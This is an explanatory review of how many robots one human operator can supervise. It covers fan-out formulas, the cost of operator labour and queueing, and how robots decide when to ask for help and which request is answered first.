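Waiting time consists of the time a robot spends in a queue while the operator is busy and the time it takes the operator to notice that the robot needs help. If the example robot waited 30 seconds on average, its fan-out would fall from 20 to 10.

The experiment to test the formula had 12 participants, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The planning software had four versions, each used by three people, ranging from a plain table to one that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the person objected.

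Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) in the busier session by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions.

Operators performed worst with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones needing attention. Only three people used each version of the software, so the result could partly reflect who they were. Still, the same problem could plausibly arise in any control room that gives operators an optimisation tool to use between calls.

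Some of these drones' waiting came from unnoticed problems, such as an operator forgetting to fire at a target or letting a drone fly into a threat area. A delivery robot that sounds an alert when it stops should avoid many such delays.

The formula probably overcorrects for queues because it counts a minute of a robot's waiting as a minute of the operator's attention. While one robot waits, the operator is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as the other robot's interaction time. Waiting makes each robot less productive but takes no extra operator time. Waiting time also depends on the size of the fleet, so a figure measured with four robots can't be reused for eight without adjustment.

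### When more robots stop helping

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared the formulas with what people could do. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. To pick up an object, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for examining a video image. After eight minutes the maze blew up, destroying any robot still inside.

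People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but not beyond that. They lost more robots in teams of six or eight than in teams of two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six, depending on how much a robot was worth compared with an object. People also became worse at choosing which robot to help next as teams grew.

| Method of estimating fan-out | Result, when the observed best was 4 to 6 |
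|---|---|
| Average number of active robots | Rose with team size; about 4 when measured with eight robots |
| NT / IT + 1 | Rose with team size; within 4 to 6 when measured with six or eight robots |
| NT / (IT + WT) + 1 | Similar for every team size, but too low |
| Performance curves from Crandall's earlier method | 3 when measured with two, four or eight robots; 5 with six |

None of the methods was reliably accurate. The basic formula did not overestimate here, but its estimate depended on how many robots each operator was supervising when the researchers took the measurements. A company that ran a trial with two robots per operator would have got a much lower estimate than one that used eight.

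Interaction time was only about 2 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, but neglect time rose sharply with team size. People with few robots had time to spare and often changed a robot's route before it reached its goal. With more robots, people left each one alone for longer. They also sent the robots deeper into the maze, which made the trips longer.

The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the type of work. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* compared teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots and found that people who had to both explore an area and identify targets could not manage 12. It cites a range of 3 to 12 robots from earlier work, depending on the task and the robots' autonomy.

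Keeping more robots active is not always useful, either. Whetten and colleagues had 48 people search for simulated explosives, alone or in pairs. When there were only bombs to find, people working alone kept an average of 3.5 robots active and found 5 bombs each, while people in pairs kept 2.2 active and found 3.6 each. The researchers treat this as no loss of performance for pairs because the difference was not significant, but only eight people worked alone in that condition, so the researchers could have missed a real loss.

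In a harder version that also had mines, pairs found about 31 mines and people working alone found 28, so a second operator added little. Whetten and colleagues think the easy mines had run out. The pairs did have attention to spare, since each member answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone. That spare attention is valuable only if the operator has something else to do, such as handling a sudden rush of calls.

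### How long the operator thinks a robot can manage

If operators interrupt robots that could have carried on, neglect time depends on the operator's judgement as well as the robot's ability. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by modelling both how long a robot can work by itself and how long a human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the two times grows. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage, and the new model was more accurate.

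Suppose the example robot can work alone for 9.5 minutes, but the operator expects trouble and checks it after only 4.5 minutes alone, spending 30 seconds each time. Each robot then takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 10 instead of 20. If engineers extend the robot's independence to 19.5 minutes and the operator keeps the same habit, fan-out stays at 10. A better screen that halved the time each check takes would raise it to 19.

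Operators can also return too late. If the robot gives no alert and the operator returns after 15 minutes, the robot will have stood idle for 5.5 of them. In a fleet of 20 such robots, only about 12 would be working at any moment. An alert solves this problem if the robot can detect that it is stuck. It helps less with a distrustful operator, who may keep checking robots that have not sent an alert.

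The finding that common models overestimate how many robots one person can supervise seems to conflict with Crandall and Cummings, whose basic formula gave reasonable estimates for larger teams and low ones for smaller teams. The difference may be due to how they measured neglect time. Crandall and Cummings ended a neglect period whenever the person stepped in, so their figures already included unnecessary interventions. Neglect times measured from the robot alone would leave these interventions out, and Olsen and Wood had found that such figures came out too high.

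*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the new model in a different setting, where the environment and the robots' behaviour varied. The new model was again more accurate than the two older ones. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within a limit, unlike the older models'. A limit is useful because a small error in a very short interaction time can make NT / IT enormous.

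In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that fan-out depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone. If so, a company that improves its robots' software also has to show operators that they can leave the robots alone for longer. Records of how often each type of robot recovered without help might be more convincing than an instruction to stop checking.

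Perkins also extended the model to operators who command robots in groups. The older formulas cannot represent group commands because they assume the operator handles one robot at a time. Group commands make much larger teams possible, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it. For example, one instruction could send 30 delivery robots around a closed street, but a robot already halfway along that street might need a different instruction.

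## What is better autonomy worth when it saves operator time?

A robot that needs help half as often saves operator time, but the value of that time depends on how often the robot asked before. If operators only respond to requests, the labour cost of running one robot for an hour is:

labour cost per robot-hour = wλS / (60u)

Here w is the hourly cost of an operator, λ is the number of requests a robot sends per hour, S is the minutes an operator spends on each request, and u is the share of paid time that operators spend on requests. Dividing by u accounts for breaks and time spent waiting for the next request.

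Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour, a robot sends two requests an hour, each request takes a minute, and operators spend 70 per cent of their paid time on requests. The robot then costs $1.43 an hour in operator labour.

| Requests per robot-hour | Labour cost per robot-hour | Saved by the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.43 | |
| 1 | $0.71 | $0.71 |
| 0.5 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| 0.25 | $0.18 | $0.18 |

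Each halving of requests saves half as much as the one before, and a robot that never needed help would save only the original $1.43. Each halving also tends to be harder, because engineers usually fix the most common problems first.

A growing fleet can offset these diminishing returns. If a company doubles its fleet each time it halves the hourly requests per robot, every halving saves the same amount. With 1,000 robots working 12 hours a day, going from two requests per robot per hour to one saves about $3.1 million a year, and the next halving saves $1.6 million. With 50 robots, the same improvements save $156,000 and $78,000. The software costs about as much to develop in either case, so a large company can justify improvements that a small one can't.

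### Paying people to watch

If operators have to watch the robots all the time, labour instead costs w / N per robot-hour, where N is the number of robots each operator watches. This cost does not depend on the number of help requests, so halving them saves nothing in wages until the company assigns more robots to each operator. At $30 an hour, going from one robot per operator to two saves $15 per robot-hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves 75 cents.

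DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2025), a working document from the French transport ministry, shows the same pattern in a fuller cost model. It compares ten automated cars with ten that have drivers, using cost assumptions agreed with the industry for around 2030. With one remote operator per car, the automated service costs 63 per cent more than the service with drivers. With two cars per operator it costs 8 per cent more, with five it costs 26 per cent less, and with ten it costs 37 per cent less. Going from one car per operator to two saves 55 percentage points, while going from five to ten saves only 11. These figures assume one field worker can look after all ten cars. If each field worker could handle only two, the automated service would still cost 12 per cent more with ten cars per remote operator.

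*Tasks of an Operations Control Center for Automated Buses* (Biletska, Beckmann and Zadek, 2023) puts the break-even point for small buses at about three vehicles per operator. A conventional minibus cost around €240,000 in its first year. An automated one cost up to €441,000 with its own operator, but about €245,000 when it was mass-produced and three buses shared an operator. Part of that drop came from the lower purchase price. *Producing the Autonomous Vehicle Kilometer*, a white paper by the consultancy P3 Group, attributes the high cost of early driverless pilots, about €3.80 per vehicle-kilometre, partly to cautious remote-assistance arrangements and partly to small scale and the fixed costs of vehicles, software and control centres.

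The most valuable improvement in autonomy may therefore be enabling robots to detect trouble reliably and stop safely, even if they request help just as often. Constant watching, with four robots per operator, costs $7.50 per robot-hour. If operators could wait for calls instead, the cost in the example would fall to $1.43. Eliminating all the remaining requests would save at most another $1.43, less than a quarter of the first saving.

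Remote driving offers less room for savings because operators can switch vehicles only between trips. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that 0.6 operators per truck could do the work and cut labour costs by 40 per cent. Below that ratio, losses from waiting rose steeply. Some waiting could still be worthwhile, since one scenario with delays had a net gain of 47 per cent.

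### Waiting and sharing operators

A company can cut labour costs by keeping its operators busier, but its robots will then wait longer for help. The standard queueing model gives a rough idea of how much longer. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that handling times vary randomly around their average. With one operator:

average wait = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the operator's time that requests take up. Twenty of the example robots together send 40 one-minute requests an hour, so ρ is two-thirds and the average wait is 2 minutes. If requests took up 90 per cent of the operator's time, the average wait would be 9 minutes.

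Sharing operators reduces waiting without making anyone less busy. If two operators each have their own 20 robots, one may have a queue while the other has nothing to do. When they share all 40, a robot waits only if both are busy.

| Robots sharing operators | Operators | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 2 | 0.8 minutes |
| 80 | 4 | 17 seconds |
| 200 | 10 | 3 seconds |

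Large control rooms can also use this advantage to employ fewer people. Eight operators could look after the 200 robots with an average wait of 24 seconds, compared with 2 minutes for ten operators working separately. However, requests would take up 83 per cent of their time, above the 70 per cent at which performance tends to suffer.

If requests from the original 20 robots rose by half, handling them would take all of the operator's time. In the standard model, the queue would then grow without limit, because requests arrive irregularly and the operator could never make up the time lost in occasional idle moments.

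In a fleet of 20 robots, the queue cannot exceed 20, and a stopped robot usually sends no further requests. If only moving robots send requests, the average wait is 1.3 minutes at the original rate and 2.8 minutes at the higher one. The standard model therefore overestimates waits for a small fleet, although leaving the operator no spare time would still be a bad plan.

How much waiting a company should tolerate depends on what its robots could earn in that time. In the standard model, two of the 20 robots are stopped on average, either waiting or getting help. A second operator would cut the average wait to about 8 seconds and put 1.25 more robots to work. If that operator costs $30 an hour, the hire is justified only if a robot's time is worth more than $24 an hour. A robotaxi's time may well be worth that much, but a pavement robot that earns $7 an hour would not justify the extra operator.

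### When fewer requests save no wages

When requests halve, a company with one operator on duty still needs that operator. Its robots will wait less, but it saves no wages until it adds robots or shares the operator with another fleet.

DGITM adds a minimum of two remote operators per service, so that somebody can supervise the other vehicles while one operator is helping. The model then finds how many people ten shuttles need if each remote request takes 3 minutes. One request in 20 also needs a half-hour visit from a field worker. With the strictest limit on interruptions to the service, 0.01 per cent of operating time, the results are:

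| Requests per vehicle-hour | Remote operators | Field workers | Cost compared with shuttles that have drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 28% higher |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | The same |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1 | 10% lower |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 10% lower |

The last tenfold improvement in autonomy saves nothing, because the service already has the smallest team the model allows. If the shuttles can share field workers with other services, costs stop falling earlier, at 0.1 requests per vehicle-hour.

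The model probably underestimates how many operators a service with frequent requests would need. The document describes the service as stopping when all its remote operators are busy, but its staffing figures match a looser rule, under which the service stops only when more vehicles need help than there are operators. Under the stated rule, a service with two operators and ten shuttles, each asking for help once an hour, would be stopped about 8 per cent of the time. The staffing table lists two operators as enough to keep the service from stopping more than 1 per cent of the time.

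Sites can get round the minimum by sharing operators. MHI Solutions' *Teleoperations Enabling Remote Options for Warehouse Workers* (2021) describes how Phantom Auto offered this to warehouses. One person could monitor autonomous forklifts at many locations and step in when one met an unexpected obstacle, so no single warehouse had to pay for an operator who was idle most of the day. However, Forkliftaction's *Driving forklifts from home* records that the company halted operations in March 2024.

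### When many robots ask at once

These calculations assume that requests are independent, but a closed street or a software fault can stop many robots at once. If the 20 robots still send 40 requests an hour but send them in groups of four, the operator's workload stays the same while the average wait rises from 2 minutes to 6.5.

An average ratio of robots to operators does not show this difference. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), for example, estimates how busy one operator would be with ten robots that are learning to handle objects such as test tubes and brushes. It multiplies measurements from a single robot by ten and gets averages between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent. The paper warns that these averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

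Some forms of assistance produce groups of requests by design. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies a method in which a vehicle requests help before it reaches a difficult spot. Software simulates several ways the situation could develop, and many operators each advise on one of them. A company could employ enough operators for at least one to start immediately, or enough for every simulated situation to get immediate attention. The second target is much more demanding when groups are large. Daw and colleagues still found that a shared centre would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

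Planning for a low risk of overload is better than planning for average demand. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) does this for automated cars joining a motorway. It uses simulated traffic to estimate how often a merging car might come into conflict with another vehicle and how long it would need supervision, then calculates the smallest number of supervisors that keeps the risk of running short below a chosen limit. That number is reliable only for situations like those in the data, which may not include a power cut that stops a whole fleet, as one did to robotaxis in San Francisco.

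*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) estimates that if every vehicle in the United States drove itself and needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, so an emergency that stopped them all would leave nearly eight vehicles for every operator in the country. The estimate of ordinary demand may also be too low, because Goodall based it on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged their automation in California in 2018, not how often they would have asked a remote operator for advice.

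Sharing operators helps with a local problem, but not with one that affects every robot. If a street closure stops 20 robots and each needs a minute of help, a lone operator will take 20 minutes. Ten operators who have no other calls can do it in 2 minutes. But if a software fault stops all 200 of the robots those ten people look after, they will need 20 minutes too. A control room that covers several cities can therefore handle bad weather better than one that covers a single city, but not a faulty update.

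Hiring enough operators for the busiest day would be very expensive. It may be cheaper to let operators answer similar requests with a single group command. A long queue also matters less if robots can wait where they cause no harm.

### Costs outside the control room

Operator wages are only part of what a request costs. A fuller estimate adds the time the robot loses and any visit by a field worker:

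cost per robot-hour = wλS / (60u) + λ(W + S)v / 60 + λfF

W is the average wait in minutes, v is the value of an hour of the robot's time, f is the share of requests that need a visit, and F is the cost of a visit. Accidents and lost customers are additional costs.

If the example robots wait 2 minutes for help and earn $7 an hour, lost time adds 70 cents per robot-hour. If one request in 20 needs a half-hour field visit, as DGITM assumes, and a field worker also costs $30 an hour, visits add $1.50 per robot-hour. That is more than the $1.43 for all the remote help, even if the field worker is never idle. Preventing one visit saves as much as preventing 21 one-minute remote requests, so a robot that learns to free its own wheels from a kerb may save more than one that only asks fewer questions.

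Robots can also create work for people who are not counted as operators. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated a hospital in which porters had to load, unload, clean and sometimes rescue the robots. The simulation used 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg but relied on assumptions about staffing and deadlines. Adding two robots took up 56.4 minutes of porters' time per 100 beds per day. Porters had 11.5 minutes less free time in stretches of at least ten minutes. The share of deliveries that were late or incomplete rose by 0.37 percentage points overall and by 0.82 points for urgent deliveries.

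Lift capacity made a much bigger difference in another of their scenarios. With porters alone, increasing it from two to four cut late deliveries from 55 per cent to 3 per cent. If a hospital's robots spend most of their time waiting for a lift, better navigation will save very little.

The value of a robot's time also depends on what it is blocking. A warehouse robot that stops in a narrow aisle may hold up five others, in which case each minute it waits wastes six robot-minutes. Paying for a second operator may then make sense even though each robot's own time is worth little.

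### What failed deliveries cost

Better autonomy can also save money by preventing failures that no operator sees in time. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares navigation software by profit instead of by success rate alone. It tests seven navigation methods on 100 simulated deliveries each, in which a Segway delivery robot carries popcorn along busy pavements.

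The model counts a delivery as successful only if it arrives on time with the food intact, and multiplies the success rate by a fee of $3.49. It then subtracts electricity, repairs, refunds, property damage and the expected cost of injuring pedestrians. Buying the robot and collecting training data are separate costs that any profit would have to recover. The researchers took prices and costs from sources such as company filings, retail listings, salary websites and US government estimates of the cost of road injuries.

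All seven methods lost money on every run, even before counting the cost of the robot. The most successful was CANVAS, software that learns to drive from human demonstrations. It completed 70 per cent of its deliveries but lost an average of $28.40 per run.

| CANVAS, average per run | |
|---|---|
| Income from fees | $2.44 |
| Pedestrian injuries | $14.38 |
| Repairs | $6.58 |
| Property damage | $6.00 |
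| Refunds | $3.89 |
| Electricity | Less than $0.01 |
| Loss | $28.40 |

One method lost only $15.75, mainly because it hardly moved. It ran out of time on 91 per cent of its runs and made no successful deliveries.

The pedestrian figure is the least certain. The researchers had no injury costs for robots of this size, so they scaled down the costs for cars in proportion to weight. But every method would have lost money even if injuries had cost nothing.

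Kim and colleagues leave operator labour out of these totals, although they list a wage of $24 an hour and a ratio of four robots per operator. With those figures, supervising their average delivery of 22 minutes would cost $2.20, or 63 per cent of the fee. At 20 robots per operator, it would cost 44 cents. They also list a "remote assistance rate" of 80 per cent, which they describe as the share of deliveries that need an operator. However, the filing they cite reports that a company's robots can navigate over 80 per cent of their environment autonomously. The mistake does not affect the losses, because the totals leave out this rate too.

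The losses are a poor guide to the finances of commercial fleets. CANVAS needed someone to go and recover the robot on 20 per cent of its runs, whereas the company in the filing reported physical help on fewer than 0.2 per cent of deliveries. But the simulated runs averaged only about 90 metres, and the same software would presumably fail more often over the benchmark's average delivery distance of 4 kilometres.

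The researchers also tried CANVAS on a real robot, which completed five of eight deliveries and hit a plant or fence on the other three. They consider this close enough to the 70 per cent in simulation to support the benchmark. But with only eight deliveries, the true success rate could be much higher or lower.

The individual prices are more useful than the overall losses. A spoiled order costs $35.42 in refunded food and lost income, about as much as 50 one-minute requests at 71 cents each. A software update that reduces requests by making the robot more confident therefore still loses the company money if more than 2 per cent of the removed requests turn into spoiled orders. An injury would cost far more than a spoiled order.

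### Do the remaining requests get harder?

The labour-cost formula gives the full saving only if the average request takes as long as before. If engineers remove the easy requests first, the average time per request will rise.

Suppose that, in the example of two requests per hour, three-quarters of requests are simple confirmations that take half a minute each, and the rest are difficult problems that take two and a half minutes each. The average is still one minute. An update that removes all the confirmations cuts requests by 75 per cent but operator time by only 37.5 per cent. Labour costs fall from $1.43 to $0.89, whereas the formula would give $0.36 if we assumed that handling time stayed at one minute.

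The remaining requests may also take longer to handle, because operators get less practice. Longer requests are especially disruptive in a small control room, where a single one can hold up the whole queue. DGITM and Goodall use a fixed handling time, so their estimates leave out this effect.

An update can also make requests shorter without making them less frequent. For example, a robot might still stop at every blocked pavement but suggest a good route, so that an operator only has to approve it. A company that wants to know how much operator time an update has saved should therefore measure operator minutes per robot-hour, and count requests separately to see whether the change came from fewer requests or shorter ones.

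### When a better interface is the cheaper investment

In the labour-cost formula, halving the time per request saves exactly as much as halving the number of requests. The two are also equivalent for lost robot time in the standard queueing model. With 20 robots and one operator, either improvement reduces the average number of stopped robots from 2 to 0.5.

An interface that cuts 10 seconds from a one-minute request therefore saves as much labour as software that prevents one request in six. For 1,000 robots that each work 12 hours a day and send two requests an hour, the interface would save about $1 million a year. A design team might save those 10 seconds by opening each request with the right camera and a suggested route on the screen. The interface is the better investment if engineers would need years to prevent one request in six.

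Improving the operator's interface is also the better choice when the robot cannot solve the problem alone at any reasonable cost. For example, a road worker may have to tell the operator whether a robot can pass. Better navigation would not remove the need for that conversation, but a button that connects the operator to the robot's loudspeaker could shorten it.

Preventing requests has advantages that the labour formula leaves out. It saves the time operators need to switch between robots and spares customers the stop. It may also prevent visits by field workers, whereas a faster screen helps only if the operator can solve the problem remotely. A faster screen can lose money if it leads operators to approve bad routes.

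Better autonomy and a better interface each make the other less valuable. When robots need help only every two hours, the same 10-second improvement saves the 1,000-robot fleet about $260,000 a year instead of $1 million. A company whose robots still need frequent help therefore gains the most from a better interface, and should not delay it in the hope that autonomy will soon make operators unnecessary.

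Some interfaces might save time by letting operators handle several requests at once. An operator could set a route for one robot and turn to another while the first follows it. *Introducing ROADS* found this feasible within limits, but its participants were alert and rested. It concludes that the limits depend less on the operators than on how long a vehicle can wait and how many missed requests the company will accept.

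In warehouses, the cost of connecting the robots may determine whether a screen that saves operators time is worth building. *Teleoperating mobile robots via VDA 5050* (2026) explains that many fleet managers use the VDA 5050 standard to coordinate robots from different makers, but the standard has no built-in support for remote operation. Companies usually build their own connections, so a screen that would save time on every robot may need separate engineering for each type.

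## When should a robot ask for help, and which robot should be answered first?

A robot should ask for help when the expected cost of carrying on alone is higher than the cost of the operator's time and the robot's waiting time. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a broken kerb and its software estimates a 2 per cent chance of getting wedged there. Sending somebody to recover it would cost $40, so the expected loss is 80 cents. One minute of an operator's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents, and two lost minutes of the robot's time at $6 an hour cost 20 cents. Asking therefore costs 70 cents, so the robot should ask. If the control room is busy and the robot would lose six minutes, asking costs $1.10 and the robot should try the kerb by itself.

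Help does not always remove the risk, so the full rule is to ask when:

(p − q) × L > A + W

Here p is the chance of failure without help, q is the chance of failure with help, L is the cost of a failure, A is the cost of the operator's attention and W is the cost of the robot's waiting. In the example, q was zero. If the robot would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of getting wedged with the operator's advice, the advice is worth only 60 cents, and the robot should not ask even when the wait is short.

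The cost of attention also depends on what else the operator could be doing. An operator on shift with no calls earns the same wage either way, so a request costs only the 20 cents of lost robot time. If answering it makes three other robots wait a minute longer, the delay adds 30 cents, bringing the total to $1.00, and the robot should no longer ask.

A robot that counts only its own losses will ignore those 30 cents. *Neglect Tolerant Teaming* (Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson, 2003) illustrates the problem with a grid world in which a gate represents the operator's full attention. If one robot claims the gate, it reaches its goal in 7 steps and the other takes 19. If neither claims it, both take 11, and if both try, both take 16. Claiming the gate is faster whatever the other robot does, so two robots that each minimize their own steps will both try, and each will take 16 steps instead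 of 11. In a fleet, central software therefore has to set the price of attention and raise it when the queue grows.

### Stop first if somebody could get hurt

This trade is acceptable when the company can lose only time and money, but a robot that might hit a pedestrian should stop. The example robot asks for help at any risk above 1.75 per cent when the wait is two minutes, but only above 2.75 per cent when the wait is six minutes. Applied to collisions, the same rule would save the company's operators time by letting robots take bigger risks with pedestrians whenever the control room was busy.

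Once the robot has reached a minimal risk condition, the rule can help it decide whether to ask for help, wait or try another route. A robot stopped on a pedestrian crossing needs an answer sooner than one beside a wall.

### How the software estimates that it needs help

| Signal | How the software measures it | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of progress | Distance moved or ground covered in the last few seconds | The robot is waiting for a slow customer |
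| Uncertainty or novelty | Several separately trained versions of the software disagree about what to do | Two routes are equally good |
| Predicted failure | A model trained on earlier attempts estimates the chance of success | The situation is unlike anything in the training data |

A robot can also need help when the versions agree. If they all learned from the same sensor data, they may all miss the glass of a bus shelter and choose the same route through it.

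*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes software that calls a person when either the novelty of the robot's situation or the predicted risk of failure exceeds a threshold. The person chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that only the highest 1 per cent of past values would have exceeded it. The software returns control to the robot only when the robot would have done nearly what the person is doing and the predicted risk is well below the threshold for a call. The gap between the two risk levels stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

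The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a ring over a peg. After training with ThriftyDAgger, the arm completed 73 of 100 attempts without help. It completed 57 when a person had watched throughout training and decided when to step in, and 49 when the software had used only one of the two measures. ThriftyDAgger also gave the arm more to learn from, with about 44 corrective actions per training attempt, compared with 20 when the person decided. But the version without the novelty measure provided 35 and still led to only 49 successes, so the amount of data does not explain the whole difference.

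In a further test, ten people looked after three simulated robot arms and played a card-matching game until an arm asked for help. The arms completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best method of asking, and participants matched 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. When participants watched all three arms continuously instead of playing the game, the arms also completed 5.1 tasks.

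A budget limits interruptions but does not ensure that each one is worth the operator's attention. The riskiest 1 per cent of situations may be dangerous for one robot but only slightly awkward for a better one. The limit is also loose. In the ring task, novelty triggered calls at 1.15 per cent of time steps and risk at 0.79 per cent, almost 2 per cent in total.

### Will help do any good?

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices' interventions made no reliable difference, so a struggling robot does not always benefit from asking for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that members of the same team trained on recordings from that experiment. To account for this finding, the software predicts both how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention.

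Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot exploring outdoors while also checking objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or found no new ground in 10 seconds. In the third, the learned software decided when to ask.

| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
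|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to a useful intervention | None | 47% | 63% |
| NASA-TLX score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Judging by these averages, the learned software mostly removed alerts that would have achieved nothing. Useful alerts fell from about eight per session to seven, while unhelpful ones fell from nine to four. But participants did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful, or trust the robot more. The researchers suggest that fixed-threshold alerts match what people expect, because they come when the robot has visibly stopped. A message giving the reason for a learned alert might help.

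The team also simulated a simple rule under which a robot asked for help when its predicted progress without help was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough. This rule achieved nearly 60 per cent of the learned software's improvement over fixed thresholds. A company could therefore get much of the benefit from a rule that its engineers can inspect.

Neither version penalizes alerts more heavily when the operator is busy. During training, the learned software gained between 6 and 11 points for a useful alert and lost 1 for a useless one. By those figures alone, an alert is worthwhile if its chance of helping is better than one in seven. That threshold may suit one person with one robot, but a fleet with a long queue would need a higher one. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of robots competing for attention to future work.

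### What wrong requests cost

In the kerb example, a missed request costs $40 and a needless one costs 70 cents. The company could tolerate 56 needless requests for every one that prevents a recovery. Operators might not, because people who keep answering false alarms learn to ignore alarms.

The ratio of needless to useful requests also rises as robots improve. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 broken kerbs a month and would get stuck at 50 of them without help. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe kerbs sends about 540 requests, which cost $380 and save $1,800 in recoveries. If better software reduces the failures to five, the same detector still sends about 500 requests, which cost $350 but save only $180. Engineers should therefore raise the threshold for requesting help after every large improvement in autonomy.

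Missed requests are harder to count, because the robot leaves no record of a call it did not make. Requests can also come late. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures automatically and calls a person, sometimes raised its warning well after the robot had begun to fail. *HELP* (2026) describes a system in which a predictive model can call the remote operator and, as a backup, so can a floor operator who walks among the robots with a portable keyboard. Two people typically look after twelve robots this way, but the arrangement would be impractical for robots spread over a city.

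### Which robot comes first?

Suppose three warehouse robots, A, B and C, called one operator in that order and are all waiting for help. A's problem takes four minutes to solve, B's takes one, and C's takes two. Each minute of delay costs 10 cents per robot, but C is blocking five others in an aisle, so its delay costs 60 cents a minute.

| Rule | Order | Cost of lost robot time |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, C | $5.10 |
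| Shortest job first | B, C, A | $2.60 |
| Greatest saving per minute of attention | C, B, A | $2.20 |

The last rule, known as Smith's rule after a 1956 paper, divides the loss from each minute of delay by the minutes of help needed. It gives the lowest possible total loss when all the jobs are already waiting and none has a deadline. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of software agents that share one person's attention, notes that if all jobs take equally long, the rule means answering the most important first.

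Deadlines change the order in which the operator should help the robots. If A is carrying goods for a lorry that leaves in five minutes, and missing it costs $40, the operator should take A first, then C, then B. This raises the cost of lost time to $4.70 but avoids the $40 loss. An urgency rule can also send help before a robot stops, by ranking robots by how soon they are likely to get stuck. However, a rule that looks only at urgency may use the operator's time on a robot that it is too late to help.

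The agents in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* can also keep looking for an answer after they ask for help, and so resolve their own requests. Stuck robots sometimes free themselves too, so a queue should let them cancel a request. Otherwise, an operator may interrupt a robot that is already moving again.

### Putting a price on each robot's need

These rules assume a fixed queue, but robots keep getting stuck while the operator works. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) models the problem as a "restless bandit", named after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose odds change even while nobody plays them. Each delivery robot passes through a series of waypoints. At each one it may move on, stay put or enter a fault state, with probabilities that depend on whether an operator is helping.

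The exact solution becomes impossible to compute for a large fleet, because each added robot multiplies the number of combined states. The researchers instead consider each robot separately and imagine charging it for every time step of attention. A robot's Whittle index is the highest charge at which help is still worthwhile. If one robot's index is 80 cents and another's is 30, the first gets the operator. With three operators, the three robots with the highest indices get help.

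In simulations small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index method came within 13 per cent of the best possible allocation. With up to 25 robots, it did better than three simpler rules. The worst of these was to help only robots that had already failed, because it left operators idle when they could have guided other robots through difficult stretches. Helping the robot with the greatest expected gain came closest to the index method, but that gain is calculated as if an operator would always be free to help the robot later.

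The index method is also much faster than a rule that looks two steps ahead. With nine robots and three operators, it took about two millionths of a second to make a choice, while the two-step rule took about a minute. But it requires every robot's chances of success with and without help, and the model leaves out switching time and differences between operators.

Later work drops some of these simplifications. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) assigns each failure to an operator according to skill, past results, workload and urgency. Yao and Wang's *Optimal Real-Time Human Attention Allocation and Scheduling* predicts when requests will overlap and schedules several people's attention around those times. *Reverse to Advance* proposes staggering the robots' work cycles so that fewer alerts arrive at once, but its experiments used single robots and so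 could not measure the benefit.

### Interventions as training data

An operator's answer can also prevent later requests. The software records the situation and what the operator did, adds this to its training examples, and retrains the program that all the robots share. DAgger methods are named after this process, "dataset aggregation."

The decision to ask can change if an answer also prevents later requests. In the kerb example, the request was not worthwhile because it cost $1.10 and the benefit was only 80 cents. If the answer also prevented one later request costing 70 cents, the total benefit would be $1.50 and the robot should ask. A large fleet gains more from each answer, because every robot can use it.

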